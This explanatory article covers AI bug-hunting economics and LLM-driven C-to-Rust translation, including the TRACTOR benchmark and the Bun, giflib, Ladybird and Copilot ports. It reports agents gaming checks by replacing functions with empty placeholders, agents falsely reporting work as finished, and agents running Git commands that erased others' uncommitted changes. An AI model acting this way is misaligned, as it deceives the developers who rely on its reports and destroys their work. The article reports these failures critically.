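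AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* agrees that the number of bugs is finite but argues that the industry is nowhere near finding them all. Each improvement in the models makes it possible to find bugs that were previously undiscoverable, which is why years of automated testing never found every bug in OpenSSL. AISLE sells such searches and benefits if customers believe this, but the evidence supports it. In Anthropic's test on open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes as the older Opus 4.6. Firefox is a weaker example because Mozilla improved its system and searched harder at the same time as it changed models. In its second post, in May, Mozilla was more cautious than in its first and admitted that its team had not yet found all the bugs.

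The other difficulty is that new code brings new vulnerabilities, which would be true even if a model could find every existing one. Suppose developers add five vulnerabilities a month, and a monthly audit finds a tenth of the existing ones, which are then fixed. The number will settle at 50, because at that point five are fixed each month and five are added. A better model that finds half of them each month brings the number down to 10, but not to zero. Fixes can also introduce bugs, as one did in ImageMagick. In a footnote to its first post, Mozilla worries that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and bugs may grow more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

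It is easier to support a more modest version of Mozilla's claim, that defenders don't need to find every bug if they can make the remaining ones too expensive to find or too hard to exploit. For example, researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with *prototypes*, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by locking the templates by default instead of fixing each bug separately. According to Mozilla's logs, the model tried this route many times and failed. Such a change protects users from bugs that nobody has found, which is also the attraction of moving to Rust. Mozilla has long used Rust in Firefox, but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++.

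### When auditors stop

In practice most searches stop when a budget runs out. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of agents looking for bugs in C and C++ projects, limited each run to two hours. For a whole project, an auditor can set a number of runs, such as the thousand that Anthropic's team made on OpenBSD. These limits keep costs predictable, but they don't depend on how many vulnerabilities are left in the code.

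Other auditors work through a list. If they rank the files first, as Carlini and colleagues did, the audit can end when it has covered every file above a certain rank. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a study of human teams, found evidence that teams do better when they survey many targets before examining any in depth. The maintainer can at least see from a finished list which code nobody has examined, but not how many bugs the audit missed in the rest.

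An auditor can also stop when new findings become rare. Böhme suggests that a client could set a maximum acceptable chance that the next generated input exposes a vulnerability, such as one in a hundred million, and use the statistics to estimate how much more fuzzing it would take to get there. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) cites a later rule for stopping a fuzzer when its coverage levels off. Such rules need a record of repeated discoveries. The CVE catalogue lists each ImageMagick flaw once, without recording how many people found it independently, so outsiders cannot calculate a Good-Turing estimate from it.

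*Mutation Analysis* (2022) recommends planting artificial bugs and counting how many the search misses. If an audit finds 80 of 100 planted bugs and 40 real ones, a simple estimate is that the code had 50 real bugs and 10 remain. This estimate is reliable only if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real ones. *Mutation Analysis* argues that artificial bugs can be as realistic as real ones, but the bugs left in ImageMagick after decades of testing are presumably harder to find than average.

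Companies can compare costs instead. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of more fuzzing, including handling the bugs it finds, with the expected cost of responding later to the vulnerabilities it would have caught. If another run costs $20 in total and has a 4% chance of finding a new vulnerability, it is worth running as long as missing a vulnerability would cost more than $500 on average. A company can estimate that figure for its own product, but a volunteer project can't easily do so because its users bear most of the damage.

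The number of reports that volunteers can handle often limits their search. Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and others asked Anthropic to slow down, but none of them had concluded that their code was free of vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which has far more staff, plans to keep searching by having its system scan each change to Firefox as developers add it. It can also search the old code again whenever a better model comes out.

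## How language models translate C into Rust

A good translation of a C program into Rust compiles, behaves like the original and contains little unsafe code. Rule-based translators have long produced Rust that compiles and usually behaves correctly, but most of it is unsafe. Language models can often infer what a piece of C is meant to do and express it in safe Rust, but they also make mistakes that the compiler doesn't detect.

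### What makes the translation hard

A C function often receives a list as two arguments, a pointer to the first item and a count. This one adds up a list of numbers.

```c
int64_t total(const int32_t *values, size_t n) {
    int64_t sum = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += values[i];
    return sum;
}
```

C does not check that `n` matches the length of `values`, so if a caller passes a count that is too large, the loop reads past the end of the list. A literal translation into Rust has the same problem.

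```rust
unsafe fn total(values: *const i32, n: usize) -> i64 {
    let mut sum = 0;
    let mut i = 0;
    while i < n {
        sum += *values.add(i) as i64;   // follows a raw pointer
        i += 1;
    }
    sum
}
```

A Rust programmer would instead use a *slice*, which is a reference that includes the length of the list.

```rust
fn total(values: &[i32]) -> i64 {
    let mut sum = 0;
    for v in values {
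        sum += *v as i64;
    }
    sum
}
```

This loop cannot run past the end, and the function needs no unsafe code. To write it, the translator has to know that `values` points to `n` numbers rather than one, that the function only reads them, and that it doesn't keep the pointer after it returns. The few lines of C here show all three. In a larger program, the length may be in a data structure, or a special value or a second pointer may mark the end of the list, and the code that shows this may be in another file.

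Even replacing a C pointer with a Rust slice can change behaviour, because the pointer can be null and the slice cannot. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, found this mistake in a model's translation of libcsv, a library for reading comma-separated data. With one setting, the C code passes a null pointer for an empty field and a non-null pointer for a field containing only a pair of quotation marks. The translation used a slice for both, so programs could no longer tell `a,,b` from `a,"",b`.

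Ownership is harder to recover than length. When a C function returns a pointer, the pointer's type does not show whether the caller has to free the memory or how long the address stays valid. Rust needs different types for memory the caller owns and memory it only borrows. C's `void *` pointers can also point to any type of data. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) gives the example of a list that stores a hash table behind such a pointer. The list's definition does not include the table's type, and a translator can find it only by reading a function that uses the list.

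Other parts of a C program affect many functions at once. *Macros* are abbreviations that C expands before compiling, and the same macro can produce different code under different settings. SPHINCS+, a library for digital signatures, uses build settings to produce 128 different programs from one set of source files. Any function can use a *global variable*. Rust treats changing an ordinary one as unsafe, so removing that unsafe code means examining every place that uses the variable. Similarly, if the translator chooses a poor Rust type for a data structure early on, every function that uses it may need rewriting later.

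Functions with similar names can behave differently in C and Rust. C's `pow`, which raises a number to a power, calculates in double precision even when given a less precise number. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation that used Rust's single-precision version and got slightly different results. In an image program, that could slightly change the colours.

### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

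DARPA (2024) launched TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, because the spread of Rust and recent progress in language models seemed to make automatic translation possible. DARPA aims for the translated code to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's code.

DARPA pays several teams to build translators, including one at Intel. Researchers at four universities share a $5 million award (Barrett-Wilt, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, 2025). Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a third project, which the company runs with the software firm Immunant and two universities.

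MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the translated code. Each translator receives the C code and its build instructions but not the tests, according to *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026). The Rust passes if it produces the same output, error messages and return code as the compiled C program in every test. For a library, it also has to leave the same data behind. The laboratory excludes tests with known undefined behaviour from the automatic score because they have no agreed right answer.

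The laboratory also counts the operations that require unsafe code, and reviewers grade the style from 1 to 5. Some of these operations are unavoidable in a library that C programs will call, because it has to accept raw pointers. The usual solution is a small unsafe *wrapper* that converts the pointers and calls a safe function. In at least one translation, Okhravi and colleagues found that the wrapper did all the work itself in unsafe code and never called the safe function.

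The first stage of test programs, Battery 01, consists of small programs, averaging about 40 lines, that never request memory while running. Battery 02 adds memory requests, shared data, function pointers and complicated macros. Its programs average about 400 lines and include image decoders. The tests also include three projects: a noise generator for computer graphics with 380 lines, SPHINCS+ with 6,611, and a modified version of libgit2, the library form of the version-control program Git, with about 100,000.

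The laboratory publishes the teams' results separately from the benchmark. Farrukh and colleagues report that in its Battery 01 evaluation, six teams translated an average of 82.2% of the programs correctly, with a range from 48.0% to 98.7%. Most of the translators that did well on short programs could not yet handle libgit2, a library a fifth the size of ImageMagick. According to Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, the TRACTOR team tried six newer translators on libgit2 and reported that only one, Schesch and Ernst's own ACTOR, "produced something even close to correct".

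### Cleaning up a transpiler's output

A *transpiler* converts source code from one language to another by fixed rules. The best-known transpiler from C to Rust is C2Rust, which Galois and Immunant developed. It replaces each C construct with the closest Rust equivalent, so every C pointer becomes a raw pointer. In an example from Okhravi and colleagues, C2Rust translates a program that prints "Hello World" into eleven lines of Rust, which call C's printing function from unsafe code. A Rust developer would write the program in three lines.

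C2Rust translates C by rules, without any understanding of the program, which helps preserve the program's behaviour. In Schesch and Ernst's tests, it correctly translated all 123 of their Battery 01 programs. But the Rust it produces is no safer than the original C. Researchers first tried to improve the translation with tools that apply more rules. One of these, Laertes, turns raw pointers into safe references where the compiler will accept them, but does not change pointers used in arithmetic. On the TRACTOR programs, it reduced the share of unsafe lines only from 70% to 66%.

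Sim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *ENCRUST*, use a language model for the cleanup:

1. C2Rust produces an unsafe Rust program that compiles and passes its tests.
2. The model takes one function at a time, beginning with those that don't depend on others. It writes a safe version and a wrapper with the old name and raw pointers, so the rest of the program can call it as before.
3. Encrust compiles the whole program and runs all its tests. If anything fails after several attempts, it restores the unsafe version of that function.
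4. When every function has had its turn, a rule-based step changes the callers to use the safe functions directly and removes the wrappers it no longer needs.
5. An agent works on what is left, such as global variables used in many files. Encrust keeps a change only if the whole program still compiles and passes.

In the example above, the wrapper would take `values` and `n`, make a slice from them and pass it to the safe `total`. The model can then write the safe function without accounting for how the rest of the program calls it.

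Sim and colleagues tested Encrust on seven common Unix commands and eight libraries, totaling 197,706 lines. All 15 still passed their tests and contained substantially less unsafe code. The perfect pass rate is less impressive because Encrust undoes any change that fails a test, so a failed translation leaves unsafe code behind instead of a broken program. The result also depends on how well the tests catch mistakes. The eight libraries came without tests, so Sim and colleagues used a fuzzer to generate 1,000 inputs for each.

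An earlier system, C2SaferRust, also has a model rewrite C2Rust's output, but without such wrappers it changed the way other programs call the functions. In Schesch and Ernst's tests, the number of correct TRACTOR translations fell from 204 to 154 out of 338. They conclude that translating from the original C works better than repairing unsafe Rust.

### Translating piece by piece

Systems that start from the C code usually split the program into parts, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and does worse as that text grows. SmartC2Rust splits the program into segments and translates each one. It then gives the model feedback in separate rounds on compiler errors, differences in behaviour between the C and the Rust, and remaining unsafe statements.

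Pieces that compile separately may not fit together. *EvoC2Rust* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts by building a skeleton of the whole program, with the data types, the first line of every function, and a placeholder for each function's code. The skeleton compiles, and the system then fills in one function at a time. It also gives the model ready-made Rust substitutes for C features, including a pointer type that allows arithmetic and a container that puts a lock around a global variable. These substitutes make the translation easier, but the resulting Rust still looks a good deal like C.

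*Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes Rustine, a tool that changes the C before translating it. Rustine expands the macros and replaces pointer arithmetic with indexing. If a loop moves a pointer along an array, for example, Rustine leaves the pointer at the start and adds a counter. The model can then translate the pointer as a slice and the counter as an index. Rustine reruns the C program's tests after these changes and undoes them if a test fails. A cheap model does most of the translation, and a stronger one takes over when the cheap one fails. But expanding the macros removes the build settings, so this method would produce only one of the 128 versions of SPHINCS+.

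Intel's IDEAS gives the model the least freedom. Ordinary software decides what to translate next and which code to include in the prompt, and the model is given one function, data structure or global variable at a time. Each Rust file starts with an instruction that makes the compiler reject unsafe code. The wrappers that let C code call the Rust code are kept separate. They allow a half-translated program to run, so IDEAS can test each piece as it goes. For a data structure, the model also writes code that converts it from C to Rust and back, with a test that nothing is lost in the conversion.

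| System | Test programs | Compiled | Passed | Unsafe code left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartC2Rust | 21, averaging 984 lines | 21 | 100% of tests | 8 lines |
| EvoC2Rust | Modules from six industrial projects | 92% | 90% | Less than rule-based tools |
| Rustine | 23, from 27 to 13,200 lines | 23 | 87% of test assertions | Less than earlier systems overall |
| IDEAS | 80 from Battery 02, 150 to 3,000 lines | Not given | 75 programs passed every test | Only in wrappers |

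The SmartC2Rust figures come from its developers and are cited by Schesch and Ernst in *Agentic translation of C to Rust*, an earlier draft of their article. When Schesch and Ernst ran the system on the TRACTOR programs, only 40 of 338 translations passed. SmartC2Rust needs a program it can run, and many of the TRACTOR tests are libraries, which need a hand-written harness for each function. EvoC2Rust also did worse when others tested it. Sim and colleagues report that none of its translations of their seven Unix commands compiled.

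A developer needed an average of 4.5 hours to finish a Rustine translation that failed some assertions. In the IDEAS result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had access to tests during the translation and got 75 programs right. Without the tests, it got 73 right. The tests helped GPT-5.4 more, raising its total from 63 to 70.

Arvinte and Cornelius also used IDEAS on a command-line version of libgit2, which has about 112,000 lines of C, and deliberately gave it no tests. Claude Opus 4.6 translated about 4,600 functions, data structures and global variables, including a group of 133 that depended on one another and had to be translated together. The resulting 116,000 lines of Rust compiled without any unsafe code. The help command worked, but others crashed immediately, including `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file.

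One cause was that the program compared two addresses instead of the data stored at them. The model had also left several file operations as empty placeholders, which the compiler accepted. A developer working with a coding agent needed eight hours to get the project's benchmark script to run without crashing and `git blame` to give exactly the right output on Git's own repository. Eight hours is little work for a program of this size, but most of its behaviour remained unchecked.

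### Giving the whole program to an agent

An agent can look up whatever code it needs, so it doesn't depend on other software to select it, but it may stop too early. Farrukh and colleagues asked an ordinary coding agent to translate whole programs in one go. The results compiled and passed their tests, but the agent had translated only 64.4% of the functions and 3.0% of the test cases. Some agents replaced a placeholder with a comment that the work still had to be done.

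ORBIT combines agents with a skeleton and checks each function after the agent marks it as finished. It translated 24 programs of 213 to 3,621 lines without human intervention. All the translations compiled and 22 passed their tests, with about 0.1% unsafe code.

ACTOR leaves more decisions to the agent. Its instructions, at most a few hundred words long, require the agent to reproduce the C program's behaviour exactly, including its bugs. The agent chooses its own order of work and can pass parts of a large program to other agents. In a second step, an agent writes tests that run the C and the Rust on the same inputs, and fixes any differences. Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR with several commercial coding agents and did not show them the benchmark's tests.

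| TRACTOR tests | Cases | ACTOR with Kiro | ACTOR with Claude Code | C2Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery 01 | 123 | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| Battery 02 | 86 | 73 | 79 | 80 |
| Noise generator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SPHINCS+ | 128 | 128 | 116 | 0 |
| Total | 338 | 325 | 319 | 204 |

ACTOR's total score is far higher than C2Rust's only because of SPHINCS+, whose 128 versions each count as a case. C2Rust fails all 128 because two files declare the same function differently and it copies the contradiction. On the other 210 cases, C2Rust gets 204 right and ACTOR gets 197 or 203. The stronger evidence for ACTOR is that it resolved the contradiction, came closest on libgit2, and produces safer code, with 50% of lines unsafe when run with Kiro, compared with 70% for C2Rust.

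Half the lines is still a lot of unsafe code, and Schesch and Ernst attribute most of it to the requirement that C programs be able to call the translated TRACTOR libraries. On CRUST-Bench, a collection of C projects without that requirement, only 1% of ACTOR's lines were unsafe. A Rust translation of ImageMagick would have to meet the same requirement if existing C programs were to keep using it.

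The testing step made the most difference on SPHINCS+, where only 36 of the 128 versions passed without it. SPHINCS+ is unusually easy to test because its hash functions scramble data so thoroughly that almost any mistake changes the output. A mistake in ImageMagick might affect only one rare kind of file, so an agent could easily write tests that miss it.

Reboot translates *interpreters*, programs that run code written in another language, such as JavaScript. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues argue in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) that dividing these programs into functions works badly because each feature involves many functions in different files. Reboot divides them by feature instead. Agents first remove features from the C program one or a few at a time, checking that each smaller version still works. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter,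 the smallest version can only print text. The agents translate that version into Rust, then restore the features step by step, testing the whole program each time.

Other agents check the work, because the main one may report that it has finished when it hasn't, or keep repeating a failed approach. If they can't resolve a problem, the system refers it to a person. Wang and colleagues translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines each into safe Rust. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and needed one to eleven human interventions of about five minutes each.

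All six translations passed every test Reboot was given and between 62% and 92% of a separate set of hidden tests. Dividing the work by feature improved scores on the hidden tests by 6% to 20% compared with using the agents alone. Wang and colleagues tried the method only on interpreters, but it might also suit ImageMagick, where developers could start with one image format and add the others in turn.

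### What the success rates measure

C2Rust follows fixed rules, so large differences between its scores mostly reflect differences between the tests.

| Test programs | C2Rust's result |
|---|---|
| Battery 01, as run by Schesch and Ernst | 123 of 123 programs |
| SmartC2Rust's 21 programs | 80% of tests |
| ORBIT's 24 programs, taken from CRUST-Bench | 5 of 24 programs |
| 87 CRUST-Bench projects, as run by Schesch and Ernst | 0 of 87 projects |

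The last score is probably zero because CRUST-Bench requires the translation to fit a Rust interface handwritten in advance, which C2Rust cannot do. ORBIT's 22 of 24 and ACTOR's 325 of 338 therefore do not show which system is better. Researchers also count success differently, with some requiring a program to pass every test and others reporting the share of all tests or assertions that passed. In the IDEAS experiment without test feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations passed 99% of the tests, but only 91% of the programs passed every test.

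ACTOR passed 56 of the 87 CRUST-Bench projects without seeing the tests and 82 when it could use them. Schesch and Ernst examined the 26 projects it passed only with the tests and found that ACTOR had made a real mistake in five. In the other 21, the tests required behavior that the C program did not have, so a faithful translation failed. Most of these systems ran on models that are now several releases old, and the same designs would probably do better with current ones.

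More seriously, translations can pass their tests and still be wrong. Hassnain surveyed 34 translators that use language models and retested the eleven whose developers had released runnable versions of both the C and the Rust. The test ran both versions on the same generated inputs and compared all their output, excluding inputs that caused undefined behaviour in the C.

All eleven had released faulty translations. Hassnain retested nearly a thousand translations, most of them single functions or small programs, and found 160 defects in 126 of them. Of these defects, 93 were wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. The true number of defects is probably higher, because the retest caught only 20% to 91% of the bugs that Hassnain planted to test it.

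Some of the mistakes are easy to see. C2SaferRust's version of the Unix command `tail` printed the last three lines of a file when asked for the last three bytes. VERT, a 2024 system, mistranslated a formula, which gave 9 instead of 15. Its records list the function as verified, although the verification tool never reached the step that compares the two versions. ACTOR's defects were mostly subtler, and about half involved reading numbers. For example, C accepts a number with a space in front of it, but the usual Rust function rejects it.

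The developers' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 faulty translations. In 81 of these, the check had never compared the C and Rust programs on an input that would have revealed the fault. Only one of the 34 research teams reported testing its check on translations known to be wrong. Thorough comparison did catch mistakes in Flourine, another 2024 system. Its fuzzer had rejected all six of the faulty translations that Hassnain found in the system's published results, but the developers had released the rejected versions instead of the accepted ones.

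## Whole-project rewrites and how they were checked

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and gets over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to port it from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Zig is a newer language than C that also leaves memory management to the programmer. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, which is slightly more than ImageMagick and far more than most programs researchers use to test translators.

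*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in the port's success.

Bun's trouble with memory came from mixing automatic and manual memory management. The JavaScript engine frees JavaScript values, but Bun's programmers had to free everything else by hand, once and at the right moment. They often got this wrong, even though they ran their tests with AddressSanitizer on every change. Many of the resulting bugs were use-after-frees, double frees and leaks, most of which safe Rust prevents. Sumner thought that porting Bun by hand would take three engineers about a year, with no time for other fixes or features, and he would never have agreed to that.

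### Eleven days in May

Sumner ported everything at once, because a gradual port needs a lot of temporary code to connect the Zig and Rust parts. The Rust was meant to follow the Zig closely, function by function, so that the team would still recognise its program, even if it didn't yet look like ordinary Rust.

Before any agent translated a file, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to write the Zig code's common patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a porting guide. Other agents then traced how the program used every field of every data structure. For fields that would be hard to express in Rust, they proposed a *lifetime*, which tells Rust's compiler how long a reference stays valid. Zig pointers, like C pointers, don't carry this information. The agents collected the lifetimes in a table, two more agents checked each proposal, and Sumner read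 through the results.

A trial on three files went well, so Sumner started the agents on all 1,448. Within about two minutes the agents were undoing each other's work, because they shared one copy of the code and some ran Git commands that set aside or erased uncommitted changes. Sumner banned those commands. A separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided the agents into four groups of 16 and gave each group its own copy. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of that code worked yet.

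Two more agents reviewed every change. They saw only the new code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the code called a C library to close a channel to another process. The library closes the channel a moment later and then frees its memory, but the Rust code freed that memory immediately after the call. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The faulty code had compiled because Rust's compiler cannot check what a C library does with a pointer.

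Sumner also split the program into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. Many of the packages had circular dependencies. After agents removed these, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, the same shortcut that left file operations missing from Intel's translation of libgit2. Others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours.

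The first version that compiled crashed on startup. After fixing that, the agents worked through Bun's commands one by one and then through its tests. Some tests start about 10,000 processes or use up every network connection the computer allows, and the machine crashed several times.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and check what Bun does when it runs a program, so they work equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. Willison (2026) describes them as a conformance suite that doesn't depend on the implementation language. Tests that call internal functions directly would have needed porting too, and a mistake in a test can hide a mistake in the program.

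In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On May 14 the whole suite passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two kinds of processor, and Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code. On Debian Linux the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

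### What the tests missed

By July, people had found 19 things that worked in the Zig version but not in the Rust one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. This is a simplified version of one of them.

```zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == index);        // Zig
```

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == index);   // Rust
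```

Both lines add a file to a list and check that it went to the expected position. Zig always runs the code inside the brackets. Rust runs the line in debug builds, which programmers use for testing, but leaves it out of release builds, the optimized versions that users get. The release builds therefore never added the file to the list, and some web pages stopped updating correctly while a developer edited them.

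Another regression occurred when text stored in two-byte units had an odd byte at the end. The Zig code had ignored the extra byte, but the Rust function that replaced that code stopped the program. A third made Bun print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr", because code that handled colour markers now ran after the name had been inserted instead of before.

In the most serious of Sumner's examples, an agent set the size of a storage block to 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit. The smaller blocks also exposed an old mistake, an index one too high, which the agents had copied from the Zig code. On Linux and macOS, the old version ran without bounds checks and would have written past the end of an array,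 whereas the Rust version stopped.

Two reviewers and more than a million checks had missed that placeholder. A test would have needed over 270,000 long file names to catch it.

About 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines, or 3.5%, are inside unsafe blocks. Most of these blocks are a single line that uses a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. Bun will always need some unsafe blocks because it still relies on large C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine. Errors inside these blocks can make the code outside them unsafe too. A personal blog post, *99 8 test coverage 0 2 undefined behavior*, discusses an early report that safe code in the port could trigger undefined behaviour even though 99.8% of the tests passed. The team now runs Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour in Rust, on a growing part of the code.

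After the merge, the team did 11 rounds of security review with Anthropic's own scanner and began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, which read files in formats such as JSON and CSS. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 fixes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has used the new Bun since June 17, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The first stable release, Bun 1.4, was out by late August, according to Willison (2026).

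### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, had not expected the technology to be good enough for the port, but concedes that the port succeeded. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) still disputes much of what Sumner concludes from it. Kelley's relations with Bun's team had broken down well before the port, so neither account is neutral.

Kelley asks how a test suite that failed to catch so many bugs in the Zig code can justify shipping a million lines of Rust that nobody has reviewed. ("Nobody" here means no person. Two agents reviewed each change, and Sumner compared much of the code with the Zig by eye, but not all of it.)

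Part of the answer is that the bugs left in the old code were ones the tests had missed, often memory errors that needed unusual timing, while a mistranslated function is more likely to break something ordinary. The 972 failing test files show that the suite caught many such translation mistakes. But Kelley is right that passing the suite can't show how many mistakes are left. The 19 regressions are only those that somebody ran into and reported.

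*The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a developer's reply, defends the port on the grounds that its procedure was careful, from the porting guide to the tests on every platform. The procedure explains why the port went so well, but it is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because Sumner doesn't report how many mistakes the reviewing agents caught or missed.

Kelley also argues that teams get rid of bugs mainly by spending time on them, whatever the language. Bun 1.4 fixes 128 bugs that people could reproduce in the last Zig version, but by then the team was also tracking leaks more thoroughly and fuzzing more code, both of which it could have done in Zig. Sumner says a fuzzer ran day and night on the Zig version, but Kelley recalls Bun's team saying on calls that they weren't fuzzing anything.

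The best evidence that Rust itself helped is that Bun now leaks less memory. After building the same project 2,000 times, the Zig version was using 6,745 megabytes and the Rust version 609. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but did not trust the fix enough to merge it, because Zig has no equivalent of Rust's automatic cleanup. The smaller program size is weaker evidence. Sumner attributes part of it to the port and part to separate work, which Kelley points out had nothing to do with Rust. Sumner does not say how long the new version takes to compile. Kelley's own compiler, which is about 600,000 lines of Zig, compiles in 16 seconds from scratch and in 90 milliseconds after a small edit.

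### giflib and thirty million pictures

Google's port of giflib is much smaller but closer to ImageMagick's work. giflib is a C library of about 3,000 lines that reads and writes GIF pictures. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the port as an example of what AI can do for the C and C++ libraries the company depends on. *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that the engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils had Google's Gemini model translate the code and then repair it repeatedly. They kept the names that other programs use to call the library, so the Rust version could replace the C version without changes to those programs.

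People had to intervene mainly to fix how the code handled pointers. Gemini's first draft got some ownership and lifetimes wrong, especially where Rust and C code pass data to each other. Rust's compiler can't catch these mistakes there. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) also concludes that such translations need continuing human oversight.

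To check the port, Google ran both versions on more than 30 million real GIFs and compared the resulting images bit by bit. It also used *differential fuzzing*, in which a fuzzer generates files and a program compares how the old and new versions handle each one. The fuzzing lasted six days and covered 200 million inputs.

Neither method requires anyone to write down the right answer, because the old program supplies it. But when the two versions disagree, somebody has to work out which one is wrong. With giflib, the comparison revealed two faults in the original C code. The decompression code handled a rare case badly, and an earlier fix had introduced a write outside the program's memory.

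Outside researchers later reported the second fault, which became CVE-2026-26740. Google had already switched its servers to the Rust version, so the flaw did not affect them. Other users had to wait for a patch. Moroney (2026) opened *CVE-2026-26740 giflib*, an entry in the bug tracker of the Linux distribution Fedora, on March 18, and Fedora closed it with an update more than ten weeks later, on May 30.

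The 30 million files also allow a rough estimate of how often the two versions disagree. If they disagreed on a share *p* of all GIFs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* random files would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If the finished port matched the original on all 30 million files, Google could therefore be fairly confident that the two disagree on fewer than one ordinary GIF in ten million.

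That estimate holds only for files like the ones in the collection. Attackers make unusual files on purpose, and the fuzzing is more relevant to those. But a fuzzer's inputs are not a random sample of what attackers will try, so the same calculation doesn't apply to the fuzzing results.

The Rust version was about as fast as the C version. Google also stopped decoding GIFs in sandboxes, which made the slowest requests faster. A sandbox limits the damage from every kind of mistake, including mistakes in the port's remaining unsafe code, so Google now relies more on that code being correct.

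A team could check a port of ImageMagick in much the same way, but some of its output is harder to compare. Resizing or adjusting a picture often involves decimal arithmetic, and two correct programs may round differently in the last digit. A test that compares their output has to allow small differences, so it will also accept mistakes that cause only small differences.

### Keeping the old version running

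The project behind Ladybird, a new web browser, has ported part of its JavaScript engine, LibJS, from C++ to Rust. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes two weeks of work that produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. Andreas Kling, who founded the project, thinks it would have taken several months by hand. He decided what to port and in which order, steered two coding agents with hundreds of small prompts, and then used different models to look for mistakes.

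The Rust code does the first half of the engine's work. It reads a JavaScript program, builds a tree that represents the program's structure, and turns the tree into *bytecode*, simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. Kling required both the tree and the bytecode to match the C++ version's byte for byte. This is stricter than comparing how web pages behave, because two different sets of instructions can give the same result on one page and different results on another. Checking both outputs also shows at which stage a mistake occurred.

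The port passed the same tests as the C++ version, 52,898 from the standard JavaScript suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running at once and compared their output for every script. The outputs could agree this closely because a compiler's output is exactly predictable. However, the Rust code has to imitate the C++ even where a Rust programmer would do things differently. Kling plans to tidy it up once the project can retire the C++ version, after which the two can no longer be compared.

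GitHub also replaced its old code gradually when it ported the program that runs agent sessions for its coding assistant, Copilot. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, argues that GitHub could not have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. The old code was in TypeScript, whose runtime already prevents memory errors, so the port is evidence about whether models can port a large program rather than about memory safety. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new version ran three to six times as fast as the old one when it worked as a separate process.

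GitHub's port of its Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust took about 14.5 weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub merged the port in 128 steps, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. During the port, the remaining TypeScript could call the new Rust code. This approach requires the temporary connecting code that Sumner wanted to avoid, but users try each new piece soon after it is finished, and when something breaks there are fewer recent changes to search.

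GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *What It Actually Took to Port the GitHub Copilot Runtime to Rust*, credits Stephen Toub with leading it but notes that colleagues reviewed the work and wrote the parts that connect the runtime to other programs. Still, no person read all of the new code. The 128 steps averaged more than 6,000 lines each, too many for a reviewer to check line by line.

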